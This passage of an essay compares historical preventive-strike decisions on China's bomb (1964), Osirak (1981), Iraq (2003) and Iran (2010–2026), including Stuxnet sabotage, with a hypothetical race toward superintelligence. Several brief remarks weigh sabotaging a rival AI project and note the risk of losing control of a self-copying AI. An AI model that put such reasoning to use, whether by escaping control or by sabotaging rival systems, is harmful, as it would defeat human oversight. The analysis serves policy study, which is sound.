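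Robert Johnson's main reason was that the United States could destroy China, but China would not be able to reach the United States for many years. A Chinese leader who used a nuclear weapon first would invite the country's destruction. China's early bombers and missiles would also be easy to destroy on the ground, which gave the United States a reason to attack them in a crisis. Johnson argued that this might make Chinese leaders more cautious about starting a crisis.

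He cited a RAND study of a much stronger China, with a hundred weapons and fairly good means of delivering them. Even if that China attacked first, modestly reinforced American forces in the Pacific could destroy enough of its remaining forces to end the serious threat to the American position. The bomb's only direct military value to China would be to deter an attack on its territory. The United States would lose some freedom to attack China with nuclear weapons at little risk of nuclear retaliation.

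He took the political effects more seriously. China might use the bomb to frighten its neighbors into accepting its demands, or test American resolve with small military moves. But he thought Washington could deal with this by reassuring its allies and keeping enough conventional forces in the region, which it was already doing.

Robert Johnson made some of the same mistakes as the CIA. A few months before the Lanzhou plant produced satisfactory uranium, his study estimated that it would be completed in 1966 at the earliest, and more probably in 1968 or 1969. His conclusion still held because it depended mostly on what China could do with a few bombs, and much less on when it would get them.

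### The costs of an unprovoked attack

His second study, *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action* (Johnson, 1964), estimates that a successful strike would delay China's program by perhaps four to five years. China could then rebuild, and the United States would have to decide whether to attack again in worse conditions. The United States also could not be sure of hitting everything the first time, because two other areas might contain plutonium facilities, and because research laboratories looked like ordinary buildings from the air.

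Robert Johnson ruled out a "power play", whether by the United States alone or with the Soviet Union, as too politically damaging. China might retaliate against Taiwan, and many countries would see the attack as a white power trying to keep a non-white one permanently inferior. It would also contradict Washington's publicity campaign to convince Asians that a Chinese bomb would not matter much.

He considered whether arms control treaties could justify a strike. If most countries agreed that no new state should build nuclear weapons, China would be defying a general rule as well as the United States. But France would probably refuse to join, the Soviet Union would be unlikely to accept a treaty without France, and no proposed treaty authorized military enforcement. By the time diplomats finished negotiating, China would probably have the bomb and other governments would have accepted it as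 a nuclear power. The United States therefore had a reason to act early, when it would have the least international support.

Sabotage seemed politically easier. A hundred men dropped from the air might overwhelm the guards at one site and damage key equipment, though they would probably die there. Stopping the whole program would require simultaneous raids, since China would strengthen its defenses after the first one. China might also make superficial repairs, so that American analysts couldn't tell from photographs whether a reactor still worked. Robert Johnson preferred to reserve sabotage for a response to major Chinese aggression.

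### The decision and the test

On September 15, 1964, Rusk, Bundy, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and CIA Director John McCone met to discuss China's nuclear program. They preferred a Chinese test to "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They would reconsider an attack if fighting broke out with China, and Rusk would ask the Soviet Union about joint measures, possibly including preventive military action. President Lyndon Johnson, who had taken office after Kennedy's assassination, approved these recommendations later that day.

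According to McCone's *Memorandum for the Record* (1964), Rusk said that precise intelligence on the timing of the test didn't matter to his policy, because the test was inevitable and he knew of no political action he would take in response.

Lower-ranking officials were still arguing two days later, and Robert Komer of the White House staff recorded the discussion in a memo to Bundy. Henry Rowen of the Pentagon said his colleagues were thinking too much about the short run. He noted that Soviet power had grown enormously in the 15 years since the first Soviet test. He said China might have crude intercontinental missiles in another 15 years, and India could probably build a bomb within a year. He thought a limited air attack could destroy the two main sites and gain two to five years.

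Robert Johnson replied that China was much further behind than the Soviet Union had been, and that countries such as Israel had their own reasons for wanting a bomb. Others asked whether an American strike would encourage Egypt to bomb Israel's nuclear facilities. Some of those present said Rowen had combined the best case for attacking with the worst case for waiting, and he cheerfully agreed. His long-range forecast has proved fairly accurate on missiles, since China first tested an intercontinental missile at full range in 1980. India, however, did not test a nuclear device until 1974.

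On September 25, Bundy again asked Dobrynin for a serious talk about the Chinese program. Dobrynin treated a Chinese bomb as a given and said it had no importance against the Soviet Union or the United States. China tested its bomb three weeks later. American aircraft collected debris from the explosion, and by October 20 scientists had found that the bomb used uranium. President Johnson played down the danger, and China promised never to use nuclear weapons first.

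A panel of former officials then reviewed American policy on the spread of nuclear weapons. One government critic told the panel that Robert Johnson had underestimated the danger, because losing two or three major cities might hurt the United States more than China. The panel considered an attack on China's facilities but did not recommend one in its January 1965 report.

### Better judgment or higher costs

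The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) gives Robert Johnson's work a lot of credit in its title, and some evidence supports this. Rusk was impressed by the first study, and Komer thought it left less reason to attack. Officials inside the government had the time and access to argue against the president's assumption, and no foreign court or inspector had to intervene.

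But the evidence that the studies changed the final decision is incomplete. Kennedy probably never saw the first one, and no record shows that President Johnson read the second, although Rusk sent him a short summary of its conclusions. Bundy thought a related paper played down the problem too much. Richard Helms, who ran the CIA's covert operations, said the White House had told him to "keep his mouth shut" when he raised the subject of an attack.

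President Johnson had other reasons to hold back. He was campaigning as the peace candidate against Barry Goldwater and wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam. Moscow's refusals in 1963 had already made joint action look unlikely, though its refusal on September 25 came ten days after the decision and could not have influenced it. Robert Johnson had also advised against a joint attack, so the advisers' willingness to try Moscow again suggests that they had not fully accepted his view.

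The decision to reject a strike doesn't by itself show how dangerous officials thought China's bomb would be. In an invented example, a strike would delay the bomb by five years. One official expects the bomb to do 6 points of harm a year and attacking alone to do 50 points in total. Another expects 20 points a year from the bomb but, with an election coming, 120 from attacking alone. The delay would prevent 30 points of harm by the first official's estimate and 100 by the second's, so both reject an attack. If Soviet help would cut the harm from attacking to 20 points, both would accept it.

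Burr and Richelson judge that an attack would have done far more harm than good. They are probably right, but that doesn't show that internal dissent would restrain a president who could attack at little risk. If the Soviet Union had agreed to help, Robert Johnson would have had a much harder case to make against an attack.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Robert Johnson's reassuring view of China's bomb assumed that the United States would keep its power to destroy China. A strategic monopoly in AI would remove that protection, so his argument would apply to a Chinese AI project only if American nuclear forces could survive it. Johnson could also study how the Soviet Union had behaved since its first nuclear test in 1949, but nobody has seen how a state with superintelligence behaves. His argument also doesn't cover the risk of losing control of an AI, because a bomb cannot copy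 itself or choose its own targets.

A competitor has more to gain from sabotaging a rival AI project than the United States had from attacking China's bomb program. The bomb program had no customers for American companies to win. China was also so far behind that a delay of four or five years would have made little difference to the nuclear balance. In an AI race where the leader is seven months ahead, a delay of a few months could decide who reaches superintelligence first.

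Officials in the 1960s also had more time. Robert Johnson began his studies around September 1962 and finished the paper on attacking China's facilities about 19 months later, in April 1964. In that time, an AI project moving at the tenfold speed imagined in the first section would make almost 16 years of ordinary progress.

The Chinese test also corrected the CIA's main mistake within four days, because the debris showed what the bomb was made of. Analysts who mistook an ordinary data center for a secret recursion might get no such correction.

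## Iraq, 1981 and 2003: a bombed reactor and weapons that were not there

Israel in 1981 and the United States in 2003 both attacked Iraq over weapons that it did not yet have or no longer had. On June 7, 1981, Israeli jets destroyed a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. In March 2003, an American-led coalition invaded to disarm Iraq but found no usable stockpiles and no active nuclear program. Because international inspectors had worked in Iraq before each attack, these cases show how a government that wants to strike treats an outside opinion about the facts, which the debate over China's bomb could not show.

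### Israel's case against Osirak

The reactor, known as Osirak, had not yet started up. In its *Statement on the Bombing of the Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981), the Israeli government cited sources "whose reliability is beyond any doubt" for its claim that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make atomic bombs. The government expected the reactor to start in July or September. After that, an attack could have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad, so Israel decided to bomb it before then.

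Israel did not expect Iraq to be able to make nuclear weapons until the mid-1980s, but it faced an earlier deadline because bombing the reactor would be dangerous once it was running. A government watching an AI project could face a similar deadline if it thought it could not destroy the finished model once its owner had copied it to other sites.

Yehuda Blum, Israel's ambassador to the United Nations, gave the UN Security Council more of the evidence on June 12. Iraq had first tried to buy a reactor of a type developed for making plutonium, then insisted on weapons-grade fuel for Osirak although its supplier offered a safer kind. It had also bought equipment that could extract plutonium, and was collecting uranium even though it had plenty of oil and no nuclear power stations. Outsiders could check much of this, unlike the information from secret sources, but it was mostly evidence of what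 Iraq wanted rather than of what Osirak could do.

Prime Minister Menachem Begin ordered the strike after what *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes* (1995), an American military study, calls "considerable internal debate". The head of Israeli military intelligence had opposed it, and so had Shimon Peres, the opposition leader. Begin narrowly won an election three weeks later.

### What the inspectors had checked

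Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Sigvard Eklund, who ran the agency, told the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981) that his inspectors had last visited in January and had accounted for all the nuclear material, including the 12 kilograms of French fuel delivered so far. Making enough plutonium for a bomb would have required surrounding the reactor core with a blanket of uranium, which an inspector would have seen. Israel claimed to have destroyed a secret laboratory beneath the reactor. Eklund said the inspectors knew about the room, which held machinery for the control rods and could not have produced plutonium.

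Blum answered with a memorandum by three French scientists. They had pointed out that Iraq could reject individual inspectors, that Osirak would get only three or four routine visits a year, and that inspectors could examine only what Iraq declared. Iraq had already kept inspectors out for a time in late 1980, citing its war with Iran. Blum also quoted an unnamed IAEA source who had told The New York Times that many people at the agency thought Iraq probably wanted a bomb one day.

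Eklund and Blum could both have been right. The inspectors had established that no material was missing, while Israel was asking what Iraq would do with the reactor several years later. Similarly, an inspector might confirm that every chip in an AI laboratory is where it should be, and a nervous rival still would not know what the laboratory planned to train next.

### A unanimous vote without a penalty

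Blum claimed self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs". He argued that no state could be expected to wait for a nuclear attack, and quoted the British jurist Humphrey Waldock, who had called it "a travesty" to make a defender accept a first blow that might be fatal. An Iraqi diplomat then read out the words Blum had omitted. In the full passage, Waldock said that states should first take grave threats to the United Nations, and could strike only if the UN failed and an attack was "manifestly imminent". Israel did not claim that an Iraqi nuclear attack was imminent in that sense.

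The Mexican representative, who chaired the meeting, objected that preventive war had long let powerful states decide for themselves what threatened them. He also accused Israel of trying to preserve its technological superiority. Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other delegates said it already had nuclear weapons or might well have them. Israel was enforcing a rule it did not accept for itself, and it stood to keep a regional monopoly. At an earlier Council meeting, Ireland's representative said he was worried that Israel claimed a right to do the same again.

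On June 19, all 15 members of the UN Security Council voted for *Resolution 487* (1981), which strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The Council called on Israel to refrain from further attacks of this kind and to open its own nuclear facilities to the IAEA. It said Iraq was entitled to "appropriate redress", but it imposed no sanctions and set up no way to make Israel pay.

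Iraq had asked for mandatory sanctions, and its foreign minister blamed the American veto when none were imposed. American records support his account. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *The Osirak Air Raid*, on June 12 President Reagan approved a strategy of condemning Israel harshly but drawing "the line on punishment". The administration had suspended deliveries of fighter jets while it considered whether Israel had broken American law by using such aircraft in the raid. Reagan's national security adviser then told him he did not have to answer that question and should treat the raid as "a political rather than a legal question."

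Israel went without the jets only temporarily, and the United States soon put more pressure on the inspectors than on Israel. The Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* reports that American officials told Congress they doubted the credibility of the IAEA's inspections. In September 1982 the agency's members rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials, and the United States walked out. It returned five months later because it had no alternative system of inspection.

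### Whether the strike worked

Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor delayed an Iraqi bomb by much. Israel estimated that the reactor could have made 8 kilograms of plutonium a year, France estimated 4, Iraq 2 and the CIA 1. At the IAEA's benchmark of 8 kilograms per bomb, Iraq would have needed one to eight years to make enough for one weapon. It would also have had to move heavy radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times without the resident French technicians noticing.

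Israel was probably closer to the truth about Iraq's intentions. Reiter reports that Saddam Hussein ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979. But Braut-Hegghammer (2011) argues in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid set off a secret weapons effort that had not existed before, while forcing Iraq onto a slower technical route. Either way, destroying the reactor did not end Iraq's ambitions. In *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), American analysts called the raid a significant setback that had probably not changed Iraq's long-range aims.

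After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret program to enrich uranium. The IAEA had missed it, and American intelligence had badly underestimated it. Analysts who remembered that mistake were determined not to repeat it in 2002.

### The 2002 doctrine

By then the raid had a much better reputation. Farley, in *In 1981, Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear*, observes that it came to seem "respectable", which probably made it easier for Americans to think about preventive attacks. Dick Cheney, who was vice president in 2002, had thanked the Israeli pilots in 1991, when he was defense secretary, for making his job easier in the Gulf War.

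That September, President George W. Bush published a National Security Strategy that made an argument much like Blum's. Because terrorists and hostile states might use weapons of mass destruction without warning, it said, the United States had to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" and might act even if the time and place of an attack were uncertain. The document called this preemption, although it was prevention. It also told other nations not to use preemption "as a pretext for aggression", but did not say who would judge whether they had.

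In October a national intelligence estimate concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not think the evidence showed a revived nuclear program. Ten days later Congress authorized force and let the president decide when it was necessary. The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators had read past the estimate's five-page summary.

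On November 8 the Security Council voted 15 to 0 for Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq "a final opportunity" to disarm and sent inspectors back with stronger powers. If they reported any obstruction, the Council would meet to consider the situation. The resolution left open whether the Council had to vote again before anyone used force, which is partly why the vote was unanimous. The American ambassador assured members that it contained no "hidden triggers", but said it did not stop any state from enforcing earlier resolutions.

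### What the inspectors found in early 2003

Inspections resumed on November 27. Hans Blix led the UN team looking for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and Mohamed ElBaradei, by then the head of the IAEA, led the search for a nuclear program. On January 27 Blix told the Council that Iraq had still not genuinely accepted disarmament, which helped the American case. ElBaradei said his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program.

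On February 5 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American evidence to the Council, with satellite photographs, recordings of Iraqi officers and drawings of mobile biological weapons factories. He described it as "facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence." The table compares three of his claims, and one Bush had made a week earlier, with what inspectors had reported by March 7 and with the 2004 conclusions of the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion.

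| American claim | Inspectors by March 7, 2003 | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq wanted aluminum tubes to enrich uranium (Powell noted that experts disagreed) | No evidence of any use except rockets | Most likely for rockets |
| Iraq had at least seven mobile biological weapons factories | No evidence of them | No evidence of them |
| Iraq had 100 to 500 tons of chemical weapons agent | Old stocks unaccounted for, with no proof that they existed | Iraq had destroyed its stockpile in 1991, and only old, abandoned shells remained |
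| Iraq had sought uranium in Africa (Bush) | The documents behind reports of a deal with Niger were forgeries | No evidence that Iraq sought foreign uranium after 1991 |

The nuclear inspectors were right, and they had stated their findings clearly before the war. Blix was more cautious. He warned the Council on February 14 not to "jump to the conclusion" that missing weapons existed, but he did not rule it out and privately suspected that Iraq was hiding something. Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 and kept poor records, so it could not prove that they were gone. An AI company would have similar trouble proving that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model.

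Blix's teams also visited sites that American and other intelligence services had suggested. He later said they had found something relevant at only three of these sites, and weapons of mass destruction at none. American officials tended to attribute such results to Iraqi concealment. This was reasonable up to a point, since Iraq had deceived inspectors for years, but each failed search should still have lowered the officials' confidence. Suppose an official is initially 90 percent sure that Iraq has weapons, and that a round of inspections would find them 70 percent of the time if they existed. After one round finds nothing, the official should be 73 percent sure. If a second, independent round with the same chance of success also finds nothing, the figure should fall to 45 percent.

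On March 7 Blix reported that Iraq was destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range. He said that verifying the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, not weeks or years.

### Going to war without a second vote

The United States, Britain and Spain had asked the Council to declare that Iraq had failed to take its final opportunity. They needed nine votes and no veto, but they had not secured the votes, and France said it would veto. On March 17 they gave up on the resolution, and Bush gave Saddam 48 hours to leave the country. The invasion began on March 20, after the inspectors had been evacuated.

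The United States and Britain based their legal case for the 2003 invasion on a 1990 UN Security Council resolution that authorized force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. They argued that Iraq's breaches of the 1991 ceasefire had revived that authorization. Most other Council members thought only the Council could decide whether they had.

Peter Goldsmith, the British attorney general, advised Prime Minister Tony Blair on March 7 that a reasonable case could be made for acting under Resolution 1441, but that a further resolution was the safest course. A week later Goldsmith had concluded that the war would be lawful, and he asked Blair to confirm that Iraq had committed further breaches. Blair's office replied that this was "unequivocally" the prime minister's view. The inquiry led by John Chilcot, a retired civil servant, could not establish on what grounds Blair had reached it. Blair, who wanted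 to act, had therefore supplied the finding that Goldsmith's legal conclusion depended on, while the inspectors were asking for more time.

### Error, pressure and selective presentation

Much of the failure was ordinary analytic error. In 2005 a commission led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, concluded that American intelligence had been "dead wrong" in almost all of its prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons. Because Iraq had a record of deceit, analysts had in effect required proof that it had disarmed. They also relied far too heavily on an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, for their claims about the mobile factories. German intelligence passed on his reports but did not let American officers question him before the war. In 2011 he admitted that he had lied. Powell said that several sources supported the story, but the Defense Intelligence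 Agency had already labeled one of them a fabricator.

British intelligence also had a bad source. In September 2002 an informant described chemical weapons stored in glass containers. According to the Chilcot report, people in the intelligence service later noticed that his description resembled the film *The Rock*, which had wrongly shown nerve agent in glass spheres.

The evidence of direct political pressure is weaker. The Silberman-Robb commission found no case in which officials made analysts change their conclusions, and neither had the Senate Intelligence Committee in its 2004 report. But the commission also said analysts worked in a setting that did not encourage skepticism. By autumn 2002 they could see that the administration was preparing for war, and an analyst who doubted that Iraq had the weapons would have been arguing against the president and most colleagues.

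Political leaders made the evidence sound stronger than it was. In August 2002 Cheney said there was "no doubt" Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The public version of the October estimate dropped many of the qualifications and obscured who disagreed. Blair wrote in the foreword to a government dossier that intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. Chilcot's inquiry found that the intelligence had not established this beyond doubt, and that the intelligence chiefs should have made that clear to Blair. However, it found no evidence that his office had improperly influenced the dossier's text.

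Bush had appointed the Silberman-Robb commission himself. Officials cited its report as proof that nobody had misled the public, but its mandate did not cover how policymakers used the intelligence. The Senate committee took up that question in 2008. Its majority found that intelligence had generally supported leaders' statements about chemical and biological weapons, but that leaders had left out disagreements and had suggested a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda that the intelligence did not support. Most of the committee's Republicans rejected the report as partisan.

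### Whether the weapons were a pretext

The best-known evidence that the weapons were a pretext for war is the minutes of a meeting in Blair's office on July 23, 2002. The head of British foreign intelligence, just back from Washington, reported that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy." Five days later Blair wrote to Bush that he would be with him "whatever". Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, said in 2003 that the administration had settled on weapons of mass destruction as the one reason for war everyone in the bureaucracy could agree on.

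But American officials seem to have believed that Iraq had some of these weapons. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war, including France and Germany, suspected the same. American troops invaded with protective suits, and the government then spent more than a year looking for the weapons, even though finding none would embarrass it. Even some of Saddam's generals were surprised when he told them shortly before the war that he had none. According to the Iraq Survey Group, he had kept it unclear whether he had such weapons, partly to deter Iran, and he hoped to restart weapons programs once sanctions ended.

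Officials probably did believe Iraq had the weapons, but they also wanted the war for other reasons. Those reasons made a strike seem worthwhile on weaker evidence, as in the first section's formula. An administration that already wanted to remove Saddam had little reason to wait a few months for better evidence, because evidence that he was harmless would have prevented the war.

### What the inquiries changed

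The UN Security Council condemned Israel in 1981 for bombing the reactor but imposed no penalty. It never condemned the 2003 invasion, and two of the invading states, the United States and Britain, could have vetoed any attempt to do so. In May 2003 it recognized them as occupying powers and gave them control over Iraq's oil revenue. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, called the invasion illegal in 2004, but he had no power to act on that opinion.

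The inquiries improved how intelligence agencies work. American analysts now have to state how confident they are, describe the quality of their sources and consider alternatives, which would have made it harder to base an estimate on Curveball. These rules do not apply to a president's speeches or require anyone to wait for inspectors. A UN panel and several scholars proposed stricter criteria for preventive force, but governments never gave an outside body the power to stop a permanent member of the Security Council.

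The people who had made the judgments also faced few consequences for them while in office. Voters reelected Bush in November 2004, and the next month he gave the Presidential Medal of Freedom to George Tenet, the CIA director who had overseen the October estimate. Blair won another election in 2005. Chilcot's report, which found that Britain had gone to war before exhausting the peaceful options, came out in July 2016, nine years after Blair left office.

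## Iran, 2010 to 2026: covert sabotage, inspectors and open strikes

American and Israeli leaders have judged Iran's nuclear program dangerous enough to attack at least three times: with malware around 2010, with bombs in June 2025, and in a wider war that began in February 2026. Like Iraq in 1981, Iran belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had admitted IAEA inspectors. The dispute centered on uranium enrichment. The same machines can enrich uranium to the 3 to 5 percent typically used in power stations or the roughly 90 percent used in bombs.

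### Sabotage without a stated threshold

Stuxnet was malware that reached the control systems of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed the speed of the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, until some broke. Meanwhile, the operators' screens showed normal readings. Security researchers discovered Stuxnet in June 2010, after it had spread to computers outside the plant.

Neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted responsibility for the Stuxnet attack. The fullest account of who authorized it is a 2012 New York Times report by David Sanger, which, as ProPublica noted, relied on unnamed American and Israeli officials. They said that the Bush administration started the program, code-named Olympic Games, and that the Obama administration continued it. Iran Times summarizes American reporting that General James Cartwright, then head of US Strategic Command,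 proposed the weapon and that Keith Alexander, director of the National Security Agency, oversaw the technical work. President Bush was skeptical but approved the weapon because he had no better option.

According to SecurityWeek, President Obama asked whether to shut the sabotage program down after the malware escaped. His advisers said it was unclear how much the Iranians knew about the code, and he decided to continue. As reported, this review was mainly about whether the operation could still work. Later attacks temporarily disabled nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then running. American intelligence agencies had concluded in 2007 that Iran stopped its weapons program in 2003, so the sabotage was preventive and targeted a plant that might one day supply a bomb.

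The people known to have reviewed Olympic Games were the president and the officials he invited to the White House Situation Room. The public doesn't know whether the government treated it as an intelligence or a military operation, which would affect what it had to tell Congress and when. The best-known legal case to come out of the operation was about the leak. Cartwright pleaded guilty in 2016 to lying to investigators about his conversations with reporters, and Obama pardoned him.

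Because the attack was secret, nobody had to say what Iran had done to justify it. A state that uses force in self-defense must report it to the UN Security Council, and other governments can then ask what the target did to warrant force. The United States filed no such report about Stuxnet. It could have cited the Council's demand since 2006 that Iran stop enriching uranium, but the Council had backed that demand with sanctions and had not authorized force.

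### What the IAEA board found in June 2025

In 2015 Iran accepted tight limits on enrichment and stricter inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Iran began exceeding the limits the following year. The IAEA later estimated that Iran held about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when Israel attacked in June 2025. By the agency's measure, this was enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

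On June 12, the agency's board found that Iran was violating its inspection agreement. According to UN Geneva (2025), 19 countries voted for the resolution, 3 voted against it and 11 abstained. Two of the board's 35 members did not vote. Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025) reported that this was the first such finding in 20 years.

The finding was mostly about Iran's past. In the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the board said Iran had failed since 2019 to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The agency had concluded that three of these sites were part of a secret, organized nuclear program that Iran ran until the early 2000s. It could not tell whether Iran had used up the material from those sites, mixed it with declared material or hidden it.

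The board said inspectors could not currently verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons, or give an assurance that the program was entirely peaceful. It did not say that Iran was building a bomb. It put off reporting Iran to the Security Council and supported the talks between Iran and the United States, which were due to resume that weekend. Israel began bombing Iran the next day. Four days after that, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told CNN that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon.

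An outsider can easily turn "we cannot rule out a weapons program" into "there is a weapons program". American officials did this with Iraq's missing stocks before the 2003 invasion. The suspicion had more basis in Iran, which had far more enriched uranium than its power stations needed and had obstructed inspectors for years. But the board had identified a problem that Iran could still fix by answering questions and opening sites to inspectors.

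### A president against his intelligence agencies

In March, the director of national intelligence had given senators a firmer answer on behalf of 18 American agencies and offices. Gabbard (2025), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement for the SSCI As Prepared*, said that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorized the program he suspended in 2003. She also said that Iran's stockpile was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons, and that more Iranians were openly discussing whether to build them. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on Iran, pointed out that the agencies had sounded more worried in 2024, when they said Iran's activities had left it better placed to make a device if it chose to.

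On June 17, President Trump said Iran was "very close" to having a weapon. Axios' *Trump dismisses Gabbard's testimony on Iran nukes* (2025) reports that, when asked about Gabbard's testimony, he said he didn't care what she had said. Later that week he told a reporter, "my intelligence community is wrong," according to PolitiFact. Gabbard then posted that Iran could produce a weapon "within weeks to months" if it decided to finish one. The Hill's *Trump says Gabbard ‘wrong’ on whether Iran is building a nuclear weapon* noted that her March testimony did not include that timeline.

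An analyst quoted by PolitiFact thought both views could be correct, because Iran might be weeks from having the fuel for a bomb without having decided to make one. Trump could have accepted the agencies' facts and argued that a hostile government with enough uranium for ten bombs was already too dangerous, whatever it had decided. That argument is serious because Khamenei could have changed his mind quickly. But it would have made the ability to build a bomb quickly the threshold for an attack, and Trump would have had to explain why that ability justified war during negotiations. He avoided that debate by saying his agencies had the facts wrong.

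Unlike the false assessment that supported the president's case for war in 2003, the agencies' 2025 assessment didn't support the president's claim, and he was free to ignore it.

### Two letters to the Security Council

Israel attacked on June 13, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22. Both governments sent the Security Council written justifications, which gave outsiders much more to examine than they ever had about Stuxnet.

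In *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025*, Israel's UN ambassador and foreign minister (Danon and Sa'ar, 2025) claimed that "reliable intelligence" showed Iran had sped up secret work on nuclear weapons. They called Israel's attack a last resort and the last chance to stop an Iranian bomb. They also cited the IAEA board's finding, Iran's threats to destroy Israel, and its plan to make 10,000 ballistic missiles in three years. They did not describe the intelligence or say what the "critical development" in the weapons program was. In *Letter dated 13 June 2025*, Iran's ambassador (Iravani, 2025) had forwarded a complaint that Israel was attacking "peaceful nuclear facilities". The inspectors could not have confirmed either Israel's claim of secret weapons work or Iran's claim that the facilities were peaceful.

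The American justification set a lower threshold. In the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (2025), the diplomat Dorothy Shea wrote that the United States was defending Israel and aimed to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. She did not claim that Iran was building a bomb, but she objected to its "potential development" of one and argued that its record of violence made it too dangerous to assume that it would never use such a weapon. She did not mention the IAEA finding, although the United States had helped introduce the resolution two weeks earlier.

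Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) calls the June strikes manifest violations of the UN Charter, which allows force only with the Security Council's authorization or in response to an actual armed attack. Israel's best reply is that Iran had already fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in April and October 2024. But those attacks were at least eight months old, and missile attacks do not show that an enrichment plant is about to supply a bomb.

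The Security Council did not settle the argument, because the United States can veto any resolution against itself. China condemned the American strikes. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had said that Israel was doing the "dirty work" for everyone. A Senate resolution requiring Trump to get congressional approval for further attacks failed by 47 votes to 53.

### Constraint or cover

Israel attacked within a day of the IAEA board's vote, but the vote can't have prompted the attack. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he had given the order in November 2024 and first planned the attack for April. The board had also supported diplomacy, but Israel didn't wait the few days until the next round of talks.

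Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 after inspectors had accounted for all of Iraq's nuclear material, and it bombed Iran in 2025 after inspectors said they could not account for all of Iran's. The inspectors' opinion therefore seems to have made little difference to whether Israel attacked, although it did affect what Israel could say afterwards. In that sense Israel used the 2025 finding as cover, though its leaders may have sincerely believed their own intelligence and also welcomed a finding that made the attack easier to defend.

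The United States made less use of the finding in its letter, perhaps because citing the board would have drawn attention to its preference for talks. The word "cover" also doesn't quite fit, because the finding was accurate. Iran had failed to answer the inspectors' questions, and 19 governments had said so without endorsing an attack.

### The war of February 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on a much larger scale and killed Khamenei. DAWN (2026), an advocacy group that considers the war unlawful, points out that nuclear talks were still under way and that Oman's foreign minister had described a breakthrough the day before.

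This time the nuclear program was only part of the case for attacking. The White House (2026) told Congress that American forces had struck targets including missile sites, air defenses, command systems and equipment for laying sea mines. In the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026), Ambassador Mike Waltz said Iran was building missiles as a shield behind which it could restore its nuclear program. Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave another reason, saying the United States had to strike first because Israel was going to attack Iran and Iran would respond by hitting American bases.

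By Rubio's account, Israel made the decision that mattered, and Washington could have gone to war without judging Iran's nuclear program for itself. In a legal analysis, Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury/Operation Roaring Lion* calls this reasoning "double preemption" and rejects it as not credible. Trump also contradicted Rubio's account, saying he thought Iran was going to attack first and that he might have forced Israel's hand.

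American intelligence again gave the president little support. In written testimony to the Senate in March, Gabbard said Iran had made "no efforts" to rebuild its enrichment capability after the 2025 strikes, according to ABC News. She left out passages when she spoke, saying time was running short. Senator Mark Warner accused her of omitting the parts that contradicted the president, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. At the same hearing, CIA director John Ratcliffe said Iran had been "unwilling and incapable" of enriching uranium to 60 percent since the strikes, according to ABC11's *Gabbard questioned on whether Iran posed 'imminent nuclear threat'*.

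The next day Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, told a House committee that before the war Iran had been trying to recover from the damage, intended to rebuild its enrichment capability and was keeping inspectors out of key sites. An intention to rebuild is a reason for concern, especially when a country may still have its enriched uranium, but it is weaker evidence than the secret weapons work Israel had alleged nine months earlier. In April, Trump said he didn't care about the uranium because it was underground.

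Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator, asked Gabbard whether the agencies had judged Iran an "imminent nuclear threat", as the White House claimed. His office's *Sen. Ossoff Presses Director of National Intelligence on Imminent Threat* records her answer that only the president could determine what was imminent, and that he had done so. Ossoff told her this was false. She had a point, because deciding how soon is too soon is partly a political choice. But estimating how many weeks Iran needed to make a bomb is her agencies' job, and she also declined to answer that question when a House member asked. If the president decides both how many weeks Iran needed and how few are too few, he alone determines whether the threat is imminent.

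Joe Kent, director of the National Counterterrorism Center, resigned on March 17, saying Iran had posed no imminent threat (Kim, 2026, *Joe Kent, top counterterrorism official, says Iran posed no imminent threat*). His resignation made the disagreement public, but it came 17 days after the first strikes.

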